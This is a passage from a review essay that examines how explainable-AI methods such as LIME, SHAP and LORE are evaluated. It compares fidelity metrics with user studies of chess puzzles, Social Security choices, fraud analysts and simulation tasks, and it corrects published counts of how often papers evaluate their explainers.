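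A more serious weakness is that the interviewers counted wrong answers as correct. Two participants concluded that the numbers in the central chart were probabilities because they lay between 0 and 1, and Dieber and Kirrane accept this, but the numbers are the coefficients of LIME's surrogate. The accepted answer to why the model made its prediction was that these numbers determine it, but the black box determines the prediction and LIME's numbers only approximate its behaviour. The researchers were also puzzled that afternoon humidity had a value of 0.31 in favour of rain when the model gave rain a probability of only 0.21. This is possible because other features pull the surrogate's prediction down, and the surrogate need not match the model.

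The interviews clearly show that newcomers cannot read the display unaided. A fidelity score would not reveal this, because it depends on the surrogate's outputs and not on how the chart looks. The interviews cannot show whether the explanation was faithful to the rain model, because neither the participants nor the interviewers had an independent record of how the model used humidity. A participant could have rated a completely wrong set of weights 10 out of 10 if the chart had been well designed.

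### Explanations that carry no information

If people mostly rate how an explanation looks, they may be satisfied with one that tells them nothing. Psychologists call such an explanation placebic, a term that goes back to experiments by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978). In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with ones they call actionable, which give people information they can use in later decisions.

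They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to solve chess puzzles with an AI assistant. The puzzles involved two tactics: forks, where one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, where a piece cannot move without exposing a more valuable one. In the practice section, the assistant recommended the best move after a mistake. One group got only the recommendation. Another also got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the remaining group got an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. After up to ten practice puzzles, participants had up to five test puzzles without help. The score for a puzzle was

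score = 1 / √(moves × seconds)

so fewer mistakes and faster solutions both raised it.

| | No explanations | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

A score of 0.129 corresponds to two moves in 30 seconds, and 0.102 to two moves in 48 seconds. The actionable and placebic groups differed significantly on the test (p = 0.024), but neither differed significantly from the group without explanations. A closing survey answered by 96 people measured satisfaction with the practice section, satisfaction with the assistant and the perceived power of the explanations. None of the three differed significantly between groups (p = 0.50, 0.85 and 0.21).

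So the test distinguished useful explanations from empty ones, but the survey did not. However, Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because participants did not finish, took over five minutes or made more than ten mistakes. The remaining 208 came from only 70 people. The analysis seems to have treated each attempt as a separate observation, and if so, the p-values are too small. Also, a non-significant difference among about 30 people per group doesn't show that the groups were equally satisfied. In the abstract, the researchers claim to demonstrate that most explanations raise satisfaction whatever their quality, but in the results placebic explanations were no more satisfying than none. They acknowledge this in their discussion and suggest that the assistant's messages may have annoyed people, since part of the screen blurred whenever one appeared.

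The same team addressed several of these problems in a larger study, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They recruited 189 Americans through the website Prolific and divided them equally among the same three conditions. Participants chose the age at which an imaginary person or couple should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension, to receive the most over their lifetimes. An online calculator supplied the correct answers. After ten practice scenarios, participants completed ten test scenarios without explanations and earned a bonus for accuracy.

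For a person who should wait until 70 to claim, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, which is true but only repeats the answer. The actionable explanation was that this person will live a long time and should therefore claim later to get higher monthly payments.

On the test, the average error was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The actionable group was significantly more accurate than the placebic group (p = 0.0025) but not significantly more accurate than the group without explanations (p = 0.07), although it earned significantly higher bonuses than both. The researchers also tested whether they could rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. With a limit of half a year, placebic explanations and no explanations were equivalent in accuracy.

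The abstract says that users rated placebic and actionable explanations as equally satisfying. That holds for only one of the three survey measures, satisfaction with the assistant, where the researchers could rule out a difference of more than half a point on a seven-point scale. For satisfaction with the practice section and for perceived explanatory power, they found neither a significant difference nor equivalence. The sizes of the differences between the two groups make the pattern clearer:

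| Measure | Advantage of actionable over placebic, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test | About 0.6 (calculated from the reported means and F statistic) |
| Perceived explanatory power | 0.30 |
| Satisfaction with the practice section | 0.23 |
| Satisfaction with the assistant | 0.04 |

Two of the three ratings differ in the expected direction, but by much less than the test scores do. With 63 people per group, a study would detect a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations only about 40% of the time. Satisfaction is therefore better described as a weak signal of an explanation's usefulness than as no signal.

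People who made smaller errors on the test were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39 between satisfaction and error) and thought the explanations more powerful (r = −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues conclude that these ratings depend more on how well people did than on which explanations they saw. Participants answered the survey after the test, so some were probably just reporting how it had gone. An explainer could therefore get good ratings only because researchers tested it on easy cases.

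Neither study used a real explainer or a false explanation. They show that people can be about as content with an uninformative explanation as with an informative one, but they don't show whether people would notice a wrong one. Very few participants in the Social Security study called themselves experts on the subject, and the researchers cite evidence that experts' ratings are more informative.

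### Sample sizes and questions in 82 healthcare studies

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies in a field where experts are often the intended users. Each study had a trained AI model, computer-generated explanations and participants who knew something relevant to the task. In 75 of them, the participants included people with formal medical training.

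The studies had 34.5 participants on average, but a few large ones raise that average. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those 21 acknowledged sample size as a limitation. Small samples are understandable because doctors' time is expensive, but they make the results imprecise. With 16 people, if half say an explanation helped, the margin of error is about 24 percentage points either way. A study that small can detect a very large difference between two explainers, but not the modest differences that are more likely between LIME and a variant of it.

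The wording of the questions matters too. Quantitative studies in the review relied mainly on closed questions and on records of what users did. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues classified the questions by their content rather than by the researchers' names for what they were measuring. The Social Security survey shows why this was wise. One of its three statements about satisfaction with the practice section was that the participant would have done worse on the test without it. A person could agree with that and still have found the practice tedious. The statements about satisfaction with the assistant included whether the participant enjoyed it. Both sets are labelled "satisfaction", but only one was related to performance, so an average rating means little unless readers can see the questions behind it.

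The review also shows that user studies rarely address faithfulness. It lists 29 studies that measured trust and 11 that measured satisfaction, but only one that measured whether the causes in an explanation matched the model's reasoning. This is unsurprising because a doctor can say whether a highlighted patch of an X-ray looks like a tumour but cannot know whether the model used it.

### Faults and needs that people can report

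Opinions are much more useful for finding out what problems users have with an explanation. If a fault troubles half of all users, there is a 98% chance that at least one of six interviewees will run into it. If it troubles one user in ten, the chance is 47%. A handful of interviews will usually find the common problems, though it can't measure how common they are. Five of Dieber and Kirrane's six participants found the central chart hard to interpret, which is compatible with anything from about 36% to over 99% of users having the same difficulty. Even the low end of that range is reason enough for LIME's developers to add a legend.

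Interviews can also bring up things the researchers did not plan to measure. They were the most common qualitative method in the healthcare review. Studies that combined qualitative and quantitative methods covered almost seven properties of an explanation on average, while purely quantitative studies covered about four. The combined studies relied on interviews especially to find out whether an explanation was relevant to the user's task and contained the information the user expected.

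Interviews can show researchers what users need before they build a method. Dhurandhar and colleagues write that experts in finance, healthcare, manufacturing and utilities told them they wanted explainers that only query the model and closely capture its behavior. According to the paper, these experts were moving away from surrogates such as LIME, which did not meet their regulatory standards. The paper does not give the number of experts or the questions they answered, and the claim favors their own method, MACEM, which fits no surrogate. But if a bank's compliance officers do have such a rule, asking them first would save its analysts months of work on a better surrogate.

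## Whether metric scores predict what people understand

If the explainers that score best on metrics also helped people most, researchers could use metrics instead of user studies. Checking this requires testing what people understand rather than asking for their opinions, since people can be about as satisfied with an empty explanation as with an informative one. Researchers mainly use three kinds of task to measure understanding.

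### Tasks with right answers

In forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed it, a person predicts the model's output from an input and its explanation. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that the explanation often reveals the output, because LIME's display includes a predicted probability. So they show people explanations for some inputs and test them on others.

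In counterfactual simulation, a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predicts the output after a change to the input. For example, a loan officer might be asked whether the model would accept the refused loan applicant if the applicant had a clean payment record. The applicant's LIME list gives "more than two missed payments" a weight of −0.22. An officer who adds 0.22 to the surrogate's prediction of 0.30 gets 0.52 and answers yes, while one who adds it to the model's actual output of 0.27 gets 0.49 and answers no. The surrogate's error of only 0.03 is enough to change the answer.

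The third task is the person's real job, such as deciding loan applications with and without explanations. The comparison needs a middle condition in which loan officers see the model's score but no explanation, because the score alone may change their decisions. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an early test of SHAP with five anaesthesiologists for omitting this condition (*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*).

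Simulation tasks are the closest human counterpart to fidelity metrics. The causal local explanation metric in the MAPLE paper amounts to counterfactual simulation by a computer instead of a person. The evaluator changes the input and works out what the explanation implies. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) similarly treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be a person or a language model. So if any metric can stand in for people, a fidelity metric should be able to do so on a simulation task. Decision accuracy is less closely related to fidelity because it also depends on how good the model is and what the person already knows.

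### LIME helped people predict a model on tables but not on text

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The black boxes were neural networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative and predicted from census records whether someone earned over $50,000. The students tried one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which gives a rule that almost guarantees the same prediction whenever it applies.
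- Prototype, which points to the most similar known example. It is a neural network in its own right and explains its own predictions.
- Decision boundary, which shows step by step how to edit the input until the prediction changes.
- A composite of the other four.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of its output for the original input. The model was wrong on half of the forward test items, so a student who always gave the true label would score 50%. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the model "thought what it did".

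Before seeing explanations, students were right 63% of the time on text and 71% on tables. The table shows how many percentage points they gained, over both tests, and their mean ratings:

| Explainer | Text: gain | Text: rating | Tables: gain | Tables: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 4.78 | 11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 3.86 | 5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 4.45 | 1.7 | 4.20 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 3.85 | 5.3 | 4.61 |
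| Composite | 3.8 | 4.47 | 0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's gain on tabular data is statistically significant (p = 0.014), with a 95% interval from about 2 to 20 points. This is weaker evidence than it would be from a single comparison, because ten independent comparisons with no real effects would produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by test instead, Prototype improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points (p = 0.032), and nothing else was significant.

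The ratings did not predict these gains well. LIME had the highest rating on text, where it hardly helped, and the composite had the second highest on tables, where it helped least. Hase and Bansal also looked at individual answers in the counterfactual test. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points, so they found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers but could not exclude a modest link.

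One of their examples suggests why LIME did worse on text. The model classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, but switched to negative when "bittersweet", "rich" and "human" were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". LIME's explanation gave a baseline of 0.91 and a weight below 0.04 for each of the three original words, so a student who read it correctly would have expected the review to stay positive. LIME's text surrogate is trained only on deletions, so it can't predict the effect of a new word such as "devoid". A fidelity score computed on deletions would not detect this failure, but one computed on replacements might.

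The study did not score the explainers on any automatic metric, so it can't show directly whether metrics and people agree. It does show that the gain from the same explainer can differ a lot between two kinds of data. A metric validated on tables may therefore need validating again on text.

### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) studied professionals rather than students. Three fraud analysts reviewed real payments to an online retailer that were hard for the retailer's own model, a random forest variant, to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then the data with the model's score, and finally both with an explanation listing six features. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for tree-based models) or TreeInterpreter, another explainer for such models.

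Half of the payments in this experiment were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues thought this was unrealistic and repeated the study with the same analysts a year later. They used the real fraud rate of 15%, let analysts escalate doubtful payments to a senior colleague, and raised the sample to 500 payments per condition. They also added two sham explainers, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

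Their main measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. With their settings, a dollar of missed fraud cost almost four times as much as a dollar of wrongly blocked sales.

| Analysts saw | 2021: accuracy | 2022: accuracy | 2022: revenue lost | 2022: seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 |
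| With TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 |
| With random features | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62 |

In the 2021 study, the score appeared to make analysts less accurate, and explanations appeared to recover some of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues say in their abstract that all the explainers improved accuracy over the score alone, but none of those differences was significant. In the 2022 study, the score made analysts more accurate. Explanations did not measurably improve accuracy further, and as a group they slowed the analysts down. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

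LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions in the 2022 study and also the largest loss of revenue, though the loss was not significantly different from the others. Two measures of human performance calculated from the same decisions can therefore rank explainers differently, and a metric that predicted one ranking would fail to predict the other. With 15% fraud, an analyst who approved every payment would catch none of it but still be 85% accurate, better than any condition in the table.

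The analysts' opinions were unstable too. In 2021 they liked LIME least. In 2022 they said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME, 27% with TreeSHAP and 24% with the score alone. The questions had changed, and the analysts saw the explainers one after another with TreeSHAP first, so practice may account for part of the difference. They rated the sham explanations lower than the real ones, so they could evidently tell sensible explanations from silly ones, but this made no difference to their decisions.

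*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) scored explainers for this fraud task automatically, by measuring how well each one's features matched those that analysts consider important. For fraudulent payments, TreeInterpreter scored 2.21, TreeSHAP 2.15 and LIME 2.05. LIME came last on both this score and revenue, perhaps because it gave nearly the same explanation every time. Jesus and colleagues found that it used only 34 of the 111 features and listed the same feature in 90% of cases. But this agreement is weak evidence that the score predicts revenue, because the interval for LIME's score overlaps with those of the other two explainers, the differences in revenue may be noise, and the score relies on human judgement.

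### Studies that used both kinds of measure

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) evaluated the same explainers with automatic metrics and a user study. The black box was a linear support vector machine that classified film reviews. LIME and Anchors explained single predictions, while a logistic regression and a decision tree approximated the whole model. The researchers recruited forty-two people online and timed them as they labelled reviews as positive or negative, with and without explanations. Participants also rated all four explanations of one review and, for another review, chose the explanation they trusted most.

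| Explainer | Automatic score | Satisfaction (1–5) | Most trusted by (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Agreed with the model on 99% of reviews | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Agreed with the model on 76% of reviews | 2.96 | 9 |
| Anchors | Rules correct 65% of the time | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Correlation of 0.92 between weights and effects of removal | 2.55 | 2 |

The automatic scores can't be used to rank all the methods, because only the first two measure the same thing. For those two methods, fidelity gives the same order as satisfaction and trust, with logistic regression first on all three. Speed gives a different order, because people answered faster with rules than with lists of weighted words. Anchors saved the most time, but only one person trusted it most.

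The agreement on logistic regression also doesn't mean that people noticed its fidelity. It imitates the model almost perfectly because both are linear. Participants' comments suggest that they trusted explanations whose words sounded relevant to films, and a logistic regression fitted to thousands of reviews tends to pick out such words. The timing results also need care, because Cesarini and colleagues measured how fast people answered but don't report how often they were right, and most people can tell whether a film review is positive without help.

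In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) gave 62 people and a neural network almost the same task, which was to recognise the emotion in partly hidden photographs of happy and angry faces. The photographs showed only the 5% to 60% of pixels that scored highest for importance to the network's prediction. Three methods produced the scores: the plain gradient, layer-wise relevance propagation and guided backpropagation. All three need access to the network, so they are not model-agnostic.

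People did best with guided backpropagation, then relevance propagation, then the gradient, while the network's accuracy produced no clear order. The title calls the two kinds of metric "not correlated", but the paper compares ranks and gives no correlation coefficient, which would mean little with only three methods. The two could differ because the human test measured whether the pixels showed the emotion to a person, while the automatic test measured whether they were enough for the network to recognize it. For example, a mask that keeps the outline of a mouth helps a person see a smile whether or not the network used the outline.

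A newer study does compute correlations, though with a language model between the metric and the people. Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Arena*, had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of tabular models on eight qualities, including faithfulness. For SHAP and LIME, they compared its faithfulness ratings with two kinds of metric. The first removes features in order of importance and measures the change in the model's output. The second measures stability when the input changes slightly. Rank correlations run from −1 to 1:

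| Compared measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Feature removal and GPT-5.4's faithfulness rating | −0.13 |
| Stability of the feature ranking and GPT-5.4's faithfulness rating | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4's ratings and human ratings | 0.69 |

The feature-removal metric had almost no relation to rated faithfulness, although it tests faithfulness more directly than stability does. Stability was strongly related to the ratings, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues warn that this may only be because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME. The prompt also named the explainer, so GPT-5.4 could have rated SHAP by its reputation.

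The last two rows don't show that people rate stable explanations highly. Even if all three measures covered the same explanations, correlations of 0.75 and 0.69 would allow the correlation between stability and human ratings to be anything from about 0.04 to nearly 1. But the human ratings came from 48 people who judged six explanations of a single case about a telephone customer. Hase and Bansal had also found ratings to be a poor guide to performance.

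### Language models in place of participants

Other researchers replace the participants of simulation tests with a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains one agent model with explanations and another without, and scores the explainer by the difference in how accurately they predict the black box:

Sim = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

The thesis justifies this by citing an established positive correlation between simulatability and how useful people judge explanations to be. Hase and Bansal's results make it doubtful that this correlation holds in general. Subtracting the accuracy without explanations is still a good idea, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does the same when it tests language models' explanations of their own behaviour.

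In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) show what can go wrong without that subtraction. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with explanations from LIME and two other families of methods. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, the classifier was wrong on half of the items. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, the language model still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs correctly on several datasets. It must therefore have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without having seen any of its predictions, presumably because the same texts mislead both models.

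Explanations from all three families changed the scores only a little. The gains were clearest on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where prior knowledge helped less. The pattern differed for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the four language models tested.

Researchers can try to fix this by hiding the class names, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0" and the language model has to learn from the examples and explanations, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately useless explanation that only names the class, and it beat every real method of its type. They recommend including such a baseline, testing with more of the classifier's mistakes and using several language models. A high score from a simulated participant is therefore not yet good evidence that an explanation would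 help a person.

### How a metric and a user study can both be right

Small samples explain some of these disagreements, but larger samples would not remove them all. An explanation can be faithful but too long to use. A computer can add up the dozens of terms in MAPLE's longest lists of features at each test input, but a loan officer can't. An explanation can also be easy to use but wrong, like the surrogate that used debt in place of missed payments. Officers who relied on it would do well until they met an applicant with only one of the two problems.

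Metrics and task scores also treat errors differently. A fidelity metric averages the size of the errors, whereas a task score usually counts wrong answers. The surrogate's error of 0.03 mattered for the loan applicant because the changed application was close to the threshold of 0.5. For an applicant at 0.95, an error of 0.2 would not change the answer. An explainer with a larger average error can therefore lead to more correct predictions.

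Finally, the person may not need the explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model picked up the same signals as the analysts, so even a faithful explanation would add little. In such cases, a failure to improve decisions reflects the task and the people doing it, and is weak evidence about whether the explanation was accurate.

### What a metric can replace

A fidelity metric can replace a user study only for ruling explainers out. Someone who relies entirely on an explanation can't predict the model more accurately than the explanation does. If a surrogate gives the wrong class for 30% of changed applications, officers who follow it perfectly will be wrong on 30% of them. A high score doesn't guarantee that officers will predict the model well, because they may misread the explanation or ignore it. When the goal is better decisions, the metric can't rule explainers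 out either, given that analysts with random features lost no more revenue than analysts with real explanations.

None of the studies above correlates an automatic metric with how accurately people simulate a model or make decisions. Comparing rankings of whole explainers is a weak way to test for such a correlation, because two unrelated rankings have a one in six chance of matching exactly with three explainers, and a one in 24 chance with four. Cesarini and colleagues could therefore have learned little even from a perfect match.

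Comparing individual explanations would provide far more data. The bank could take 200 applications, change one feature in each, and measure how far the prediction of LIME's surrogate is from the model's on the changed version. Officers would predict the model's decision on the same changed applications, some with the explanation and some without. If the explanation helped most where the surrogate's error was small, the bank would have reason to trust the metric for that model and task. Using only LIME would also avoid the problem in *XAI-Arena*, where a difference between SHAP and LIME could be mistaken for a relation between two measures.

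## How often each kind of evaluation is used

Dieber and Kirrane found ten papers on model-agnostic explainers that evaluate their own method. Eight used a baseline comparison and three interviewed or surveyed users, with the MACEM paper doing both. Six of the ten compared their explainer with LIME, so Dieber and Kirrane conclude that LIME has become the benchmark.

The review doesn't give the number of papers it covers, but its text lists 34 papers with explainers for single predictions and 13 with explainers for a whole model. Nine papers are on both lists, so the total is 38. Of these 38, 26% include an evaluation of their explainer, 21% include a baseline comparison and 8% include user interviews or surveys. The summary table omits BETA, whose survey is one of the three user evaluations, and adds two papers that are on neither list, which brings the number of papers named in the review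 to 40.

### At least five papers had evaluations that the count missed

The most surprising gap in Dieber and Kirrane's table is the dash in place of LIME's own evaluation. They write that none of the publications assess LIME's performance, apart from Sokol and Flach, who used it to demonstrate their taxonomy. The dash is wrong, because the original LIME paper reports six experiments, three of them with people. Dieber and Kirrane may have meant that later papers use LIME as a benchmark without testing it, and they are right that few had tested the version for tabular data.

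At least four other papers on the list contain a baseline comparison that the count leaves out. In one of them, *Nothing Else Matters*, LIME's developers Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced a successor called aLIME and compared it with LIME. aLIME is an early version of Anchors and explains a prediction with an if-then rule. In their example, the model almost always predicts an income of at most $50,000 for anyone not educated beyond high school, whatever the person's other features. A rule's coverage is the share of inputs it applies to, and its precision is how often the model makes the same prediction for those inputs.

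A LIME explanation doesn't show which other inputs it applies to, so Ribeiro and colleagues assumed that it applies to every input within a certain distance and varied that distance. On two datasets, with 400-tree models as black boxes, aLIME was more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. They acknowledge that the datasets suited aLIME, because two short rules covered 65% of the inputs in one and 81% in the other. They also concede that finding out how far people would extend a LIME explanation requires testing people. This limitation matters because their opening question is whether humans can accurately predict a model's behaviour, and they answer it with simulated users.

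*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE, another explainer that produces rules. LORE generates inputs similar to the explained one, fits a decision tree to the black box's decisions on them, and reads a rule off the tree. It also lists the smallest changes to that rule that would reverse the decision. The comparison with LIME used three datasets and three kinds of black box. One of its metrics, called hit, is the share of explained inputs for which the surrogate and the black box choose the same class:

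| Black box | German loans: LORE / LIME | COMPAS: LORE / LIME | Adult income: LORE / LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.00 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.00 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants with scores for their risk of reoffending. LORE scores higher than LIME in six of the nine pairs and lower in three. The researchers tried LIME with between two and ten features and reported its best result, which favors LIME. But hit is a version of the point metric that Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar rejected, and an explanation that just repeated the black box's class would always score 1.00. LORE's fidelity score has a different weakness, because it is measured on the same generated inputs that the decision tree was trained on. The researchers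 also claim that LORE's rules are more comprehensible than LIME's weights, but they support this with a worked example and leave experiments on human comprehension to future work.

*L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) proposes two ways to estimate Shapley values with less computation when features have a natural order or layout, like the words in a sentence. To score a word, L-Shapley changes only that word and its near neighbours. C-Shapley further limits the changes to unbroken runs of words. The paper compares both with LIME, Kernel SHAP and an older sampling method on three text classifiers. Each method queried the model four times for each word in the text. The metric was the average fall, over 1,000 texts, in the log-odds of the predicted class after masking the words each method ranked highest.

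No method was best on all three datasets. L-Shapley was best on film reviews, and the two new methods, L-Shapley and C-Shapley, both beat the others on news articles. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley was far ahead and LIME came second, ahead of L-Shapley. The developers did not invent the metric, and one of their two methods lost to LIME on one dataset, so this comparison favored the developers' methods less than many of the other comparisons did.

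The remaining paper, *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019), looks for the smallest realistic change to a person's data that would reverse a decision. It compares its method with three others that do the same, on coverage and on the size of the change. Each test used 500 people the model had turned down. One of the three baselines works only with random forests, and another only with linear models. LIME would have been an awkward baseline because it does not search for changes that reverse a decision.

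The number of comparisons with LIME also needs correcting. Dieber and Kirrane count LIME-SUP among the six in their text, although their table correctly gives its baseline as K-LIME. K-LIME was the natural baseline for Hu and colleagues' LIME-SUP because both methods cover the whole input space. The BETA paper compared its rules with LIME on fidelity, but Dieber and Kirrane count only its survey. Removing LIME-SUP and adding BETA, aLIME, LORE and the L-Shapley paper gives nine comparisons with LIME.

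| | Original count, 38 papers | Corrected count, 40 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Any evaluation | 10 (26%) | At least 15 (38%) |
| Baseline comparison | 8 (21%) | At least 14 (35%) |
| Evaluation with people | 3 (8%) | At least 4 (10%) |
| Comparison with LIME | 6 (16%) | At least 9 (23%) |

The corrected figures are minimums because other blanks in the table may also be mistakes. For example, the table has a dash for influence functions, even though Khanna and colleagues took their test with mislabelled emails from Koh and Liang's paper on that method.

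### Some of the 40 papers don't belong there

At least six methods on the list are not model-agnostic. Besides influence functions, Fisher kernels and layer-wise relevance propagation, three others need access to the inside of a network: activation maximization, which creates an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path to the explained input; and class activation maps, which use the network's internal image features. Without these six, 34 papers remain, and at least 13 of them (still 38%) contain an evaluation.

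At least two other papers propose no explainer, so there was no new method to evaluate. *Explainability Fact Sheets* is a scheme for describing explainers, and another paper is a guide to boosted regression trees, published in the *Journal of Animal Ecology* in 2008. Leaving these two out raises the share to 41%.

After these corrections, baseline comparisons are still much more common than evaluations with people, by at least 14 to four, and LIME is still the most common comparator, as Dieber and Kirrane found. Their suggestion that only about a quarter of the papers contain an evaluation no longer holds. The corrected shares apply only to these papers, because Dieber and Kirrane do not describe how they searched for them or what they counted as an evaluation.

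### One in five among 312 conference papers

Nauta and colleagues made a larger and more systematic count. They searched for papers from 2014 to 2020 at 12 major computer science conferences, using title words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". The search returned 606 papers. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and irrelevant work, which left 361 papers, of which 312 introduced an explanation method. They then read the main text of each paper and recorded how it evaluated its explanations:

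- 33% relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing.
- 58% included a quantitative evaluation.
- 22% included a user study.

The last two groups must overlap. Only 67% of the papers went beyond anecdotes, so at least 13% had both a quantitative evaluation and a user study.

Among the papers with a user study, 23% used domain experts, which is roughly 16 papers, or about 5% of all 312. A later review, *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024), misreports the 23% as a share of all the research, which makes evaluation by experts look more than four times as common as it was.

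The share of papers with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly over the years, while the share with only anecdotes fell. The share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews found less evaluation. In one by Nunes and Jannach, cited by Nauta and colleagues, only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Nauta and colleagues take the difference as a sign that evaluation has become more extensive, but note that their choice of conferences may have contributed.

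This count includes quantitative evaluations that do not measure faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues define 12 properties that a good explanation should have. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 73 measured just one of these properties and 56 measured two, so fewer than a third measured three or more. When a paper measured only one, it was often coherence, which is how well an explanation agrees with background knowledge and beliefs. For example, an evaluation might score an image classifier's heatmap by how much it overlaps with the region a person has marked, which tests plausibility even though a formula produces the score.

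These figures are also less informative about model-agnostic explainers than the size of the review suggests. Three-quarters of the papers explain neural networks, and only 15% present a method that works with any model. About half build interpretability into the model instead of explaining a finished one. Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices, so they will have missed any user study that appeared only there.

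The bachelor's thesis *Investigation and Comparison of Evaluation Methods of Model-Agnostic Explainable AI Models* (Oedayrajsingh Varma, 2022) collected evaluation metrics from the literature and checked which had been used for five model-agnostic explainers (LIME, SHAP, Anchors, PASTLE and CASTLE). PASTLE and CASTLE date from 2021 and add reference points or clusters to a list of feature weights. The thesis lists 20 metrics that suit model-agnostic explainers and need no participants, but only fidelity was commonly used. All the tests with people used stand-in tasks instead of the real task that the explanations were meant to help with.

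That finding comes from a count limited to papers that introduce an explainer, so it leaves out what others later learned about these explainers. For example, the fraud analysts in the studies by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues used LIME and a version of SHAP on real payments. Such follow-up work has become more common. Nauta and colleagues found only one paper from before 2018 that applied or evaluated explanation methods without introducing one, compared with three from 2018, 16 from 2019 and 29 from 2020.

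### How 0.7% and one in five can both be right

A more recent count found human studies in 0.7% of papers on explainable AI, a far lower figure. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had terms suggesting human evaluation in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a human study in 128 of the rest.

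The calculation has two steps:

(253 / 18,254) × (128 / 253) = 1.39% × 50.6% = 0.7%

Suh and colleagues read papers only in the second step. They assumed the other 18,001 papers included no human study because their titles and abstracts lacked the right keywords.

The search was quite restrictive because it required "human", "user" or a similar term just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". It would match "user evaluation" but not "evaluated by users", where the order is reversed. It would also miss "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research, because "study" was not a search term. Nor were "survey", "questionnaire" or "participants". Dieber and Kirrane's own abstract would not match, although it clearly describes their six interviews as a "usability study, involving participants who are not familiar with LIME".

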